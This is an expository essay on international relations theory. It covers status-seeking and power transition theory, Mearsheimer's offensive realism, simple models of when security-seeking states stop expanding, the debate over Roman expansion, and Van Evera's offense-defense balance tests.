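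People who had written about losing status said they valued status more than those who had described a typical day. They also spent more in the game on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon found a clearer pattern when he accounted for how much power people had at work. Among those who had written about losing status, people with little power spent more than average and people with a lot of power spent less. Power made no detectable difference among those who had described a typical day.

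Renshon calls this strong evidence that the fear of losing status impairs decisions. That seems too strong a claim about people in general, because it rests on how the effect varied with power. The experiment also threatened a person's standing among colleagues rather than a country's standing among states. Renshon relies on research suggesting that leaders feel threats to their group as threats to themselves, and he accepts that the experiment overstates the effect if leaders feel group threats less strongly than personal ones. Players also had no choice about being at war, so the result is more relevant to why leaders persist in failing wars than to why they start them.

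Most of the senior officials had a good deal of power by ordinary standards, but Renshon argues that such power does not make national leaders immune, because power is relative. A president who believes the country is in decline may feel weak despite commanding a large army.

### When recognition is refused

A state with a status deficit may want only a better place within the existing order. Steven Ward's theory explains how it might come to reject the order itself. Ward distinguishes distributive dissatisfaction, the wish for more of some resource, from normative dissatisfaction, unhappiness with the rules and institutions that justify who has what.

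Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, describe how a rising state that wants more recognition can come to challenge the international order. The leading states repeatedly rebuff its requests, and its leaders conclude that they cannot get what they want without much broader changes to the order. They may then build up their forces to challenge it more effectively. Ward's main example is Japan before the Second World War.

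Domestic politics helps to drive the change. Leaders who advise patience can argue that good behaviour will eventually bring recognition, but each refusal of recognition makes this harder to believe and helps their hard-line rivals. This could explain why some rising states openly attack the rules long before they could win a major war, even though a rising state usually has good reason to reassure others until it is stronger.

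*Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* suggests that established powers may refuse another state recognition, even though it takes little to grant, because they are anxious about their own position or because the rights that come with higher status conflict with their other interests. They may also fear that granting a claim would undermine ideas that support order at home and abroad. The article's example is the American refusal to treat Japan as an equal before the Second World War.

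On this view, the established powers share responsibility for the conflict. According to *The Status of Status in World Politics*, Michelle Murray goes further, arguing that the failure to recognise rising powers' claims is the main cause of spirals during shifts in power. Rynning and Ringsmose quote the British historian E.H. Carr, who had earlier argued that those who profit most from an order can keep it only by making it tolerable to those who profit least.

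Established powers may also refuse recognition to a state because its conduct already alarms them, in which case the conflict causes the refusal rather than resulting from it. To support Ward's account, a historian would have to show that the state's aims were limited before the refusals and grew because of them. If the aims did grow for that reason, a state's dealings with others can create or increase its greed.

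### Power transition theory

In 1958 the American political scientist A.F.K. Organski put dissatisfaction at the centre of a theory of major war. He argued that peace is more secure when one state is clearly the strongest, whereas many theorists at the time thought that an even balance of power kept the peace. The strongest state sets up rules and institutions that suit it, and the states that benefit from them support them. Weak states that dislike the arrangement can do little about it.

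Industrial growth eventually upsets the international order, because some countries grow faster than others. A satisfied rising state has no reason to fight, but one that believes it receives less than it deserves has a motive to overturn the order. It gains the means as it approaches the leading state's strength, which is when Organski thought major war was most likely.

Later power transition theorists generally define power as a country's output multiplied by its government's capacity to make use of it, and they consider a challenger to have reached parity when it has 80 per cent of the leading state's power. Suppose a challenger starts at 60 per cent, and its economy grows by 5 per cent a year while the leader's grows by 2 per cent. If neither government becomes more or less effective, the challenger will reach parity in about ten years and equal the leader's power about eight years later.

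Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974*, which describes the book's data, lists the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars among the conflicts they studied. They chose conflicts in which major powers took an active part, made an all-out effort or risked losing territory or population. There are so few wars on this scale that reclassifying even one could noticeably change the results.

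Power transition theory gives both motives and structure a role. In some versions, a major war requires both parity in power and dissatisfaction with the order. In Glaser's terms, the dissatisfied challenger is usually greedy, since it wants a larger share of the order's benefits, but it could be a security seeker if it is dissatisfied because the order leaves it exposed to attack.

### The trouble with measuring dissatisfaction

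Researchers can estimate a country's economic output fairly well, but they have struggled to measure how satisfied it is with the international order. Greve and Levy review the main attempts.

| Indicator of dissatisfaction | Reasoning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening alliances | States prepare to fight over the order | Satisfied states also draw together when someone threatens them |
| Alliances unlike the leading state's | Similar alliances suggest shared interests | States with strong common interests may not need a treaty |
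| Military build-up | A state arms to change the order | A satisfied state may arm because its rival has |
| High cost of borrowing | The state cannot easily finance its development | Lenders also charge more when they expect a war |

Three of these indicators would also rise if a state simply feared attack, so a statistical test that used them could not tell a challenger that wanted to remake the order from a security seeker caught in a spiral. The cost of borrowing has a further weakness, because some governments avoid foreign loans on principle. The finance minister who reformed Japan's finances in the late nineteenth century, for example, saw them as submission to foreign control. Organski and Kugler wrote that satisfied powers do not fight, but Greve and Levy cite Britain in 1914 and 1939 and the United States in 1917 and 1941 as counterexamples.

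None of the indicators measures the gap between what leaders think their state deserves and what it gets. Greve and Levy therefore recommend detailed case studies alongside statistics, and examine the war of 1894–95 between China and Japan. The two countries had competed for influence in Korea for two decades, with several crises. Japan had industrialised while China largely resisted change. Japan decided on war only once it had reached parity with China, which fits the theory's claim about timing.

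It is hard to isolate Japan's motive for going to war with China in 1894. Japan had economic interests in Korea and worried that a new Russian railway would bring Russian power closer. Its leaders also resented their place in an Asian order centred on China and wanted Europeans to accept Japan as a great power. Levy later described the war as a regional means to that global end. Japan did gain European recognition, but a government that wanted only to keep hostile powers out of Korea would also have had reason to fight.

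### Whether the challenger or the leader attacks

Organski expected the dissatisfied challenger to start the war. Greve and Levy note that this is theoretically awkward. A challenger that attacks before overtaking the leader will probably lose, and it grows stronger every year it waits. The leading state has a reason to fight while it still has the advantage. If it attacks first, fear of decline causes the war, and the challenger's dissatisfaction may matter mainly because it makes that fear reasonable. Parity also has no special importance in the logic of preventive war or in the results of *Unfair Fights*.

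Power transition theory must also explain why the leading state lets grievances build up, when it could avoid trouble by conceding a little more each time a challenger grows stronger. Status is one possible answer, because the leader can concede trade or territory in small amounts but cannot share first place without giving it up. Power transition theorists have mostly left this argument undeveloped because they concentrate on material benefits.

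### Discontent with power and discontent with rules

Organski's challenger wants both more power and new rules, but a state could want either without the other. Cooley and colleagues criticise Schweller's scale on this point, because it measures how much a state would sacrifice for change but not what the state wants to change. They separate the distribution of military power from the rest of the international order, which includes rules, institutions, territory and status.

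| | Accepts the rest of the order | Wants to change the rest of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the distribution of military power | Status quo | Reformist |
| Wants to change the distribution of military power | Positionalist | Revolutionary |

These are ideal types. Real states fall somewhere between them and can move from one toward another. Some observers think Russia wanted security and turned against the Western-dominated order when it found that order in its way. Others think it mainly wanted status and tried to change the balance of power when it could not get recognition under American dominance. In the terms of Cooley and colleagues, Russia began as positionalist in the first account and reformist in the second, but ended up close to revolutionary in both.

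The example shows why the typology cannot show whether a state is greedy. It classifies what a state wants to change, and a security seeker could fall into any of the four categories. A regional power that felt weaker than its neighbour might try to arm, be blocked by the existing rules and come to reject them. Its aims would then be revolutionary even though it acted only out of fear.

Taking territory is also hard to classify without knowing the rules of the time. In sixteenth-century Europe, princes and their subjects regarded war as a normal part of ruling, so a prince could seize a province to gain strength without challenging the order. Cooley and colleagues contrast this with forcible annexation in 2014, the year Russia took Crimea. The order established after 1945 treats annexation as illegitimate, so annexing territory signals opposition to its rules.

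They also suggest that states with good prospects are less likely to become revolutionary. A state that expects to gain power anyway can wait, and has less reason to take risks. This may explain why many observers in the late 2010s thought that a declining Russia was challenging the order more aggressively than a rising China. Organski's theory, by contrast, implies that the rising state is the greater danger.

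### When the leading state wants change

Power transition theories usually treat the leading state as the defender of an order it created. Cooley and colleagues argue that the leading state can become revisionist too, typically as a reformist that wants to keep its military lead but objects to some of the order's rules. It may object because a new domestic coalition dislikes those rules, or because its leaders think different ones would better protect its lead.

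Cooley and colleagues place the United States under George W. Bush near this corner. The administration wanted to preserve American dominance, but it adopted a doctrine of preemption and invaded Iraq in 2003 over the objections of several allies. Those allies opposed the war diplomatically, largely by appealing to existing norms, but did not arm against the United States. Cooley and colleagues think this was partly because American policy did not threaten the allies' place in the distribution of power. This complements Glaser's explanation that Europeans were confident the United States did not want to control them.

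Cooley and colleagues take a similar view of Donald Trump's first administration, although their evidence ends in 2018. Trump had repeatedly said that the existing order weakened the United States. At least with allies, he sought less to change the distribution of military power than to reject other central parts of the order, such as its trade arrangements.

A state can break a rule without wanting to abolish it, so the American strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were not necessarily reformist. They may look that way because keeping nuclear weapons from Iran would preserve the distribution of power, and some lawyers considered the 2025 strikes illegal. But when the American and Israeli governments claimed in 2025 that time was running out, they were trying to justify the attack rather than rejecting the need to justify it.

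When a leading state turns against its own order, satisfied states may build up their forces to depend on it less, becoming positionalist in order to defend the rules. They may also look elsewhere for things the leading state used to provide, such as loans, markets or protection. Cooley and colleagues argue that enough substitution of this kind could end a state's dominance without a major war.

### Whether status is a separate motive

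Status can be a means to safety. If other governments regard a state as a great power, they may defer to it in disputes and hesitate to attack its allies. A state that wants status only for this reason is a security seeker, and a perfect guarantee of its safety would remove the motive. A state that wants recognition for its own sake would still want it after such a guarantee, so it is greedy by Glaser's definition. A state is also greedy by this definition if it wants status for commercial advantages, or if its leaders seek status to win support at home.

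The distinction between greedy and security-seeking states is less clear when a state is defending the rank it already has. Wolfers counted rank among the values that nations protect, so a leading state that fights to stay first could claim to be protecting what it has. Its challenger would then count as greedy for wanting the same position. To avoid this result, one would have to limit security to the protection of territory, independence and other things that two states can have at once.

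Psychology also makes it harder to distinguish greedy states from security-seeking ones. According to prospect theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and take greater risks to avoid them. Declining states should therefore fight harder for status than rising ones. But Greve and Levy point out that a rising state's leaders may measure their position against the rank they think they deserve. Japanese leaders in the late nineteenth century, for example, spoke often of their country's "rightful place". To leaders who think this way, staying at their current rank feels like a loss, and they may take the same risks as leaders of a declining state.

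Leaders' statements often support both status and security explanations. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, others would consider it a decadent state and its prestige in the Balkans would collapse. Renshon takes this as evidence that Russian leaders cared mostly about status. Levy and the historian William Mulligan think those leaders feared that backing down would damage Russia's reputation for resolve and shift the balance of power against it. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov said little about status and argued that Austrian control of the Balkans would threaten the European balance.

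This ambiguity affects any attempt to count wars by motive. Richard Ned Lebow coded wars since 1648 and found that standing was the dominant motive in 58 per cent and security in 18 per cent. *The Past and Future of War* also treats standing as the primary source of war, and names rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony as the most aggressive states. These figures would be strong evidence that fear has not caused most wars if they were reliable, but a researcher might code Russia's decision as a matter of standing from Sazonov's words of 24 July alone, or as a matter of security from his report of the following day alone.

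## Whether the wish for security has a limit

Anyone who sorts wars by motive has to assume that states seeking security eventually behave differently from states seeking gain. If a state could never be safe enough, it might keep expanding as long as it could, just as a greedy state would. Theorists disagree about whether a security-seeking state eventually has enough power and stops expanding.

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people never have enough power to feel secure. He attributed to everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought some people seek more power in the hope of greater pleasure, but even those who would be content with moderate power need more to be sure of keeping the means to live well. Living well takes much more than survival, so his argument would apply to wealth and comfort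 as well as safety.

### Mearsheimer on how much power is enough

Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* sets Hobbes's passage beside the argument of Mearsheimer's 2001 book. Mearsheimer (2006) explained in *Conversations in International Relations* that his argument rests on five assumptions: states live under anarchy, great powers have some ability to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want to survive, and great powers act rationally. He concludes that each great power has reason to fear the others and is safer the stronger it is relative to them.

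These assumptions alone do not rule out a point at which a state would stop seeking more power. Waltz thought states should seek only an "appropriate" amount. Mearsheimer replies that no government can work out how large a lead over its rivals would be safe, or know how strong they will be in twenty years. He argues that a state can escape this uncertainty only by becoming a hegemon, the sole great power in its system, and that "only a misguided state would pass up an opportunity" to do so.

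John Mearsheimer does not expect any state to dominate the world. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, he argues that oceans make it hard to conquer distant great powers and that nationalism makes hostile countries hard to rule. In his view, a state can at most dominate its own region. It will then try to stop any other great power from dominating another region, because a rival with no enemies nearby would be free to interfere in the first state's region.

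Mearsheimer's only modern example of success is the United States. It bought or seized land as far as the Pacific, invaded Canada in 1812, and had largely pushed the European powers out of the Americas by 1900. It later helped defeat or contain Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. But his account also suggests that other goals can limit the search for power. He thinks the United States would probably have annexed some Caribbean islands if the northern states had not objected to adding more slaveholding states. Their objection evidently outweighed any safety the islands would have provided.

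Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer’s World*, points out that Mearsheimer's theory is less extreme than it looks. Great powers expand only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and otherwise wait for a better moment. Even so, Snyder thinks such security seekers may behave in a way "virtually indistinguishable from pure aggrandizement". He also sees little security dilemma in such a world. If every great power plans to take land when it can, its neighbours are right to fear it.

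The theory is also hard to test. If a quiet state is only waiting for an opportunity, both expansion and restraint seem to confirm the theory. At the height of its power in the nineteenth century, Britain did not try to dominate Europe, and neither did the United States after 1900. Mearsheimer explains both cases by the difficulty of landing armies across water. Snyder wonders whether the reason was the water, the strength of the opponents or a lack of interest.

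Mearsheimer still holds this general view. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, an article published in the summer of 2026, he writes that states under anarchy "have no choice but to compete", as quoted in an India's World piece of the same title.

### War aims that grow during a war

States sometimes raise their demands after a war has begun. The American political scientist Eric Labs studied this pattern in his doctoral thesis, *Fighting for more* (Labs 1994), and in a 1997 article that Snyder lists as a work of offensive realism. Labs argued that governments expand their aims when battlefield success gives them a chance to gain power relative to other states.

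The Korean War fits this description. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States first aimed to restore the old border. Its landing at Inchon that September turned the war in its favour, and it then sent its forces north to unify the country. China intervened and drove them back, and the United States returned to roughly its original aim.

Growing aims do not show that a state's wish for security is unlimited. Suppose a province would add 4 to a state's safety, but invading it in peacetime would bring losses of 6. Once the state's army is at the border and the defenders are in retreat, the expected losses might fall to 3. The state would then want to take the province, though it values safety as much as before. A greedy state that valued the province's mines at 4 would also want to invade only after the expected losses fell. American aims in Korea shrank again when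 expected losses rose, which suggests that these losses influenced both the growth of those aims and their reversal.

### A model with a stopping point

Defensive realists think that a security seeker will usually stop well before it dominates its region. According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, many of them expect this where geography, technology or social organisation favours defence. Snyder puts the argument in terms of marginal value. A state keeps acquiring power as long as the safety added by the next gain is worth more than any other use of the same resources. If each gain adds less safety than the last, the state eventually stops.

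A simple model can illustrate this. Let a state's chance of survival be

*P* / (*P* + *T*),

where *P* is its own power and *T* is the threat it faces. Suppose *T* is 10 and each unit of power costs 2.5. If the state values survival at *V*, it should keep adding power as long as

*VT* / (*P* + *T*)² > 2.5.

If *V* is 100, the state stops at 10 units. The first unit raises its chance of survival from zero to 9 per cent, which is worth about 9. An eleventh would raise it from 50 to 52.4 per cent, which is worth 2.4, less than the state would give up for the unit.

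| Value of survival (*V*) | Power at which the state stops | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50% |
| 400 | 30 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 190 | 95% |

All three states face the same threat and the same prices, yet one buys nineteen times as much power as another. Snyder makes a similar point about Waltz and Mearsheimer, arguing that aggression follows from Mearsheimer's five assumptions only if great powers also value security very highly. If so, two theories meant to explain conflict by structure differ mainly in what they assume states want.

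Rivals' reactions can make the search for power futile. If a state and its rivals both start with 10 units of power, and the rivals match every unit it adds, its chance of survival stays at one half however many it adds. A state that foresees this has no reason to begin. A state that is already ahead can become less secure by expanding. Suppose it has 30 units against a threat of 10, and conquers land that gives it 10 more. If its rivals become 10 units stronger in response, its chance of survival falls from 75 to 67 per cent.

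If a state ranked survival above every other good without exception, no loss of money, comfort or lives would stop it from acquiring power until it ran out of resources. In the model, when the threat is fixed, each extra unit of power raises the chance of survival, which approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. The state would still refuse a conquest that lowered its chance of survival, such as the one that set off its rivals' build-up.

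Mearsheimer could object that the model leaves out the special value of hegemony. Defeating the last serious rival might reduce *T* from 10 to zero all at once. The state with 30 units, which values survival at 400, would gain 25 percentage points of safety, worth 100 to it. It would be willing to acquire up to 40 more units of power if they were certain to achieve this. This is one way to explain his claim that a state with a marked lead over its rivals will behave more aggressively.

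But a state that tries to become a hegemon may fail. If failure meant destruction, the same state would need more than a 75 per cent chance of success even if the attempt had no other drawbacks, because it already has a 75 per cent chance of surviving. Mearsheimer counts five great powers besides the United States that made serious attempts, and all five failed. He regards such attempts as reasonable gambles that came close to succeeding. The value of being a hegemon is therefore not enough to justify trying to become one, although the five failures do not prove that the odds were poor each time.

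### A statistical test

In *Offensive Realism, Defensive Realism, and the Role of Constraints*, Rudloff (2013) tested whether states try to maximise power or buy only as much as they need. In the model of offensive realism, a state spends all its available resources on power, so it should arm, form alliances and enter disputes more as its economy grows. In the model of defensive realism, a state buys enough power to be safe at the lowest cost, so it should do these things more as threats grow. Rudloff measured threat as the total military spending of the other major powers.

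The data cover nine major powers from 1820 to 2000, leaving out 1917 to 1945. Neither the offensive nor the defensive realist model did well over the whole period. Before 1917, however, major powers spent more on their forces and were more likely to enter alliances after the others raised their military spending. Economic growth did not have the effects that offensive realism predicts. After 1945, the main support for defensive realism was that states were less likely to leave alliances when threats grew.

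Before 1917, major powers matched only a small part of each other's increases in military spending. A major power typically added about $28 million to its spending for every extra $1 billion that the others had added the year before. If seven rivals each reacted this way to one state's build-up, together they would add about 20 cents for every extra dollar that state spent.

Rudloff's results suggest that states' search for security through arms and alliances was limited, at least before the First World War. The results are less useful for explaining conquest, because neither the economy nor threat clearly predicted whether a state entered a militarised dispute. The measure of threat is also crude because it counts friends' spending along with enemies'. A larger French army would make Britain look more threatened even when the two were partners.

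### The moving frontier

A state could have a limited wish for safety and still expand repeatedly if each conquest gave it something new to defend, as happened to Britain in India. A government that would give up a buffer to protect its capital doesn't need another buffer beyond it. It may want one once its citizens have settled in the first buffer and the treasury relies on taxes from it. The Soviet Union's buffer states in Eastern Europe raise the same question of whether the government still considered the land expendable.

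Expansion can also make defence easier. On a map of equal squares, a state of one square has four sides to guard, while a state of nine squares, arranged three by three, has twelve. Its frontier is three times as long, but it has nine times as much land to tax. Whether it should keep expanding depends on the people it would have to rule, the distance to the new border and the strength of the neighbour beyond it. Glaser thinks that whether a security seeker should expand depends partly on these factors.

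### The dispute over Rome

The moving frontier has long been a popular explanation for the Roman Empire's growth. From the late nineteenth century until the 1970s, many historians believed that Rome built its empire while defending itself and its allies. The American historian Tenney Frank argued in 1914 that Rome wanted to keep the peace by preventing the rise of rivals. This theory of "defensive imperialism" resembles the explanation many Romans themselves gave.

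Supporters of the view that Rome expanded for security point to how slowly it annexed the places it defeated. Rome beat Macedon in 197 BC and withdrew its army from Greece three years later. It made Macedonia a province only around 148 BC, after two more wars. A state that simply wanted land would presumably have taken it sooner.

The historian William Harris challenged this view in 1979. He emphasised that Rome went to war almost every year for long periods and that its leading families had strong reasons to want war. Military success brought glory and helped a man's political career, while conquest supplied plunder, slaves and land. The consuls, who commanded the armies, normally held office for only one year, so they had little time to win a victory. Harris's argument also weakens the evidence from Macedonia, because Rome could profit from defeated states and make them obey without governing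 them.

If Harris is right, a perfect guarantee of Rome's safety would not have ended its wars, since ambitious consuls would still have wanted victories. Rome would count as greedy, though it might also have been afraid.

Arthur Eckstein, another historian of Rome, replied in 2006 with a structural argument. He agreed that Rome was aggressive but argued that it was no more aggressive than its neighbours. They all lived in a violent anarchy, so Rome's warlike habits cannot explain why Rome, rather than a neighbour, built the empire. Eckstein credited much of Rome's success to its skill in managing alliances and absorbing outsiders.

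Eckstein's comparison is good evidence against the view that Rome was uniquely warlike, but it does not establish that fear drove the wars, since a region full of states seeking plunder and glory would also be violent. Perhaps constant danger had led all these societies to admire military success, in which case anarchy would help explain their greed without making them security seekers.

Rome eventually limited its expansion. Augustus, the first emperor, reportedly advised his successor to keep the empire within its existing borders, and Hadrian gave up his predecessor's conquests in Mesopotamia in AD 117. This suggests that at least some Roman rulers thought the burdens of another frontier could outweigh its benefits.

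### When physical safety is not enough

The stopping-point model treats security as protection from attack. Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, argues that states also need "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are. People get this sense from routines, especially with other people, because routines let them know what to expect and how to act. They can become attached even to harmful relationships that provide it.

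Mitzen applies this idea to rivalries between states. Each government in a long conflict knows who its enemy is and how to respond to it. Peace might make both countries physically safer but leave them unsure of their roles. Two security seekers might therefore cling to a conflict they could escape. Some states hold rigidly to their routines, while others can examine and change them. Mitzen therefore thinks peacemakers need to pay attention to routines as well as threats.

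Mitzen uses the Cold War and relations between Israel and the Palestinians after the Oslo accords of the 1990s to illustrate the idea, not to test it. It is also uncertain how far a theory of individual minds applies to a state. Officers, arms makers and politicians who benefit from a rivalry might prolong it even if nobody's sense of identity depended on it.

If Mitzen is right, no amount of power would necessarily end a rivalry between security seekers. But her argument explains lasting hostility better than it explains endless conquest, because a state that destroyed its familiar enemy would also lose the routine of rivalry.

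### How much power survival requires

Mearsheimer's argument also assumes that great powers have good reason to fear for their survival. Gowan objects that defeat has rarely destroyed a great power in the past two centuries. The victors left France intact after Napoleon, Austria after 1866 and most of Germany after the First World War. Gowan counts only one real exception, the division of Germany after 1945. He overlooks Austria-Hungary, which broke up as it lost the First World War, though its own nationalities did much to cause the breakup.

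Rendall argues that weak states often survive too, so the model above is too harsh in giving a state with no power no chance of surviving. If a state that values survival at 400 had an 80 per cent chance of surviving whatever it did, and its power affected only the other 20 per cent, it would stop at about 8 units of power instead of 30.

A security-seeking state that is unlikely to be destroyed has less to gain from dominating its region, but a failed attempt is also less dangerous to it. Reckless policies can therefore persist even if they do not make states safer.

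Rendall uses this point to criticise the evolutionary reasoning behind Waltz's theory. Economists had argued that markets favour profitable behaviour even when firms calculate poorly, because unprofitable firms fail. One of them, Stephen Enke, compared the survivors to houseflies that happen to be inside a warm house on a cold night. Waltz similarly expected competition to favour states whose policies promoted their survival. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that competition was seldom fierce enough to leave only the best-adapted firms, and Rendall thinks her objection applies even more strongly to states.

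A reckless state's methods may even spread after its defeat. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer much of Europe, and other states copied it even though France eventually lost. A unified, nationalistic Germany later became stronger than France. The spread of nationalism fits Rendall's view that competition can favour expansionist beliefs whether or not they make states safer.

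## Whether the ease of attack makes security seekers expand

The power a security seeker needs depends partly on how easily its neighbours could invade. Many structural theorists therefore expect security seekers to expand when attack is easy but not when it is hard.

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a state has $10 billion worth of forces. If invading it successfully would take $30 billion worth, the ratio is 3, and a rival of equal strength would fail. If new weapons cut the cost to $13 billion, the ratio is 1.3, and a slightly stronger rival could win. The balance is separate from the distribution of power, since a rival with $40 billion worth of forces could conquer this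 state at either ratio.

The ratio also affects arms races. At a ratio of 3, a state can offset $9 billion of new enemy forces by spending $3 billion. If those forces can also attack, the enemy must spend another $1 billion to offset them, and the next reply costs a third of that. The race soon dies out, as Jervis argued it would when defence has the advantage. At a ratio below 1, each reply costs more than the last.

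Scholars disagree about what the offense-defense balance should include. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, counts geography, weapons, the popularity of governments and the willingness of other states to help a victim. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, leave alliances out because their model has only two states. The balance may also vary with the size of the forces. According to *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, simple models of ground invasion suggest that extra spending helps attackers when forces are small and defenders when they are large. This may have happened in Europe, where revolutionary France's mass armies could bypass border forts, but by the First World War armies were big enough to cover the whole western front, leaving attackers no way around.

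### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis combined the balance with a second variable, whether forces meant for defence look different from forces meant for attack.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Security seekers arm and behave like aggressors | Arms still alarm others, but states can find compatible policies |
| Forces look different | States can arm without alarming others, but aggression remains possible | Security seekers are safe, and aggressors give themselves away |

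Security seekers have the most reason to expand in the two worlds where attack has the advantage. Even if they can buy purely defensive weapons, those weapons may be so expensive or ineffective that striking first seems safer than waiting.

Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to the world at the top right. Defence was usually easier, but states backed their fortresses with mobile armies that could also invade. Europe before 1914 resembled the world at the top left because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. He argued that they would have been in the safest of the four worlds if they had understood the weapons of the time. Van Evera likewise thinks that conquest has rarely been easy in modern times, though leaders have often believed it was. If so, much of the expansion that theorists blame on easy conquest resulted from leaders' mistakes about the conditions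 they faced, and structure alone does not explain it.

### How easy conquest could push a security seeker to expand

Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. A security seeker has the most direct reason to expand when its borders are hard to defend, because it then wants strong points, raw materials and more distance between its enemies and its cities. Jervis expects that borders which are easy to cross will keep moving until they reach mountains, rivers or some other obstacle.

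A state may not have to conquer a neutral or undeveloped country to benefit from it as a buffer. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan because it had few roads and no railways, so Russia could not use its larger army against India. When Britain and Russia later divided Persia into spheres of influence, the Russians wanted assurances that the British would not build threatening railways in the British sphere.

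Easy conquest also makes small gains more valuable because a state can use them to make larger ones. Suppose two rivals each have 10 units of strength, and a small country between them has 4. If an attacker needs 3 times the defender's strength, conquering the small country takes 12 units, so neither rival can do it. If an attacker needs only 1.3 times the defender's strength, it takes 5.2 units, and either rival can do it. A rival that absorbed the country's strength would then have 14 units, more than the 13 needed to defeat the other. Each rival therefore has reason to seize the country, if only to keep it from the other. A firm guarantee of the country's neutrality would remove that reason, but Van Evera argues that states trust agreements less when conquest is easy, because cheating brings larger gains.

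The reward for striking first also grows as attack gets easier. If two rivals have 10 units each and a surprise attack by either would destroy 3 of the other's, the attacker would then have 10 against 7, a ratio of about 1.4. That is enough to win if attackers need 1.3 times the defender's strength, but far too little if they need three times.

States that could lose a war quickly also have less time to judge one another. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army because a war would be decided before reservists could mobilise, which would take three or four weeks. Jervis notes that such states have to find allies in advance and react to ambiguous signs of danger. They may therefore mistake more security seekers for aggressors.

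Van Evera's other mechanisms make disputes more dangerous without always leading to conquest. When conquest is easy, states resist each other's gains more fiercely, and small shifts in power give them a stronger case for preventive war. They keep more secrets and build arms faster. They are more likely to take what they want without warning and dare others to reverse it. Some of these effects make conquest even easier, since states buy more offensive weapons and feel obliged to support allies that start wars.

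Easy conquest might also make states more cautious. Van Evera cites a 1995 paper in which Fearon argued that war becomes riskier when it could end in total defeat. Van Evera considers the logic sound but has found very few policymakers who reasoned this way. He also accepts that states may unite more readily against an aggressor when they fear that one conquest will help it make another. In the late 1930s, by contrast, Britain and France believed that defence had the advantage and were slower to resist Germany.

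### Why a link with war does not reveal motive

Easy conquest tempts greedy states and also frightens security seekers. Van Evera's first mechanism is opportunistic expansion, in which a state attacks because it can now win easily. Easy conquest would therefore be linked to war whether states were motivated by greed or by security.

The earlier condition for taking a province, that *g* + *s* exceeds *c*, shows the problem. Suppose that a change in weapons lowers the cost of conquest, *c*, from 8 to 4. A greedy state that feels safe and values the province's mines, *g*, at 5 stays at home before the change and attacks after it. A security seeker puts no value on the mines, but its neighbour can now invade more easily too, so the safety it would gain from the province, *s*, rises from 1 to 5. It also stays at home before the change and attacks after it.

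Expansion is better evidence of greed when defence is clearly easier than attack, because a security seeker then has less need of the land. Jervis's account of Germany between the world wars fits this pattern. The British and French expected another war of trenches and fortifications and kept a fairly unthreatening military posture. Germany could have felt secure if it had been content with its borders, but it looked for ways to break through such defences.

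Even this evidence depends on what leaders believed. According to Van Evera, Hitler had great faith in the offensive and feared that enemies could strangle Germany's economy. A government may therefore expand out of fear even if its army could easily hold the border. To infer greed, a historian would have to show that its leaders knew their position was strong and had other ways to get vital supplies.

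A state with a safe homeland and weak neighbours is another useful test because it can expand easily but has little need to. Van Evera describes the United States after 1815 as by far the most secure great power, yet it started wars with Mexico in 1846 and Spain in 1898. He classifies most American expansion as opportunistic. Mearsheimer's theory would instead treat it as a search for regional dominance, but these wars are poor examples of a state expanding because it fears for its vulnerable borders.

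### Van Evera's tests

Van Evera tested his theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. For each period in Europe, he rated how much military and diplomatic conditions favoured attackers, how much leaders thought they did, and how much the great powers fought.

| Period | Who had the advantage | Who leaders thought had it | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
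| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The three periods with little war are exactly the three in which leaders thought defenders had the advantage. If the eight levels of war were assigned to the periods at random, this would happen once in 56 times, or about 2 per cent of the time. Defenders actually had the advantage in four periods, and all three periods with little war would fall among those four by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The level of war matches leaders' beliefs more closely than it matches the actual advantage, as Van Evera concluded.

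These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Van Evera made the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had happened, and he rated only eight periods. The first period he rates as low includes the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia. If that period counted as medium, the two remaining peaceful periods would both match leaders' beliefs by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

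The European cases also suggest that opportunity often mattered more than fear. Prussia, later Germany, had exposed borders and tempting targets, and started more major wars than any other power. But Van Evera describes the wars of 1859 to 1870 as opportunistic. In 1866, for example, Prussia defeated Austria and took control of northern Germany while Britain, France and Russia stayed neutral. Their neutrality made conquest easier but hardly made Prussia less safe.

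Van Evera argues that attack became easier in China after about 550 BC, as mass infantry replaced chariots and siege engines improved. War became more frequent and brutal, and in only nine years, ending in 221 BC, the state of Qin completed its conquest of the others. But the argument is partly circular, because part of his evidence that attack had become easier is that conquest reduced the number of independent states from about two hundred to seven and then to one. Van Evera himself considers the Chinese test weak because historians know too little about the period to rule out other explanations.

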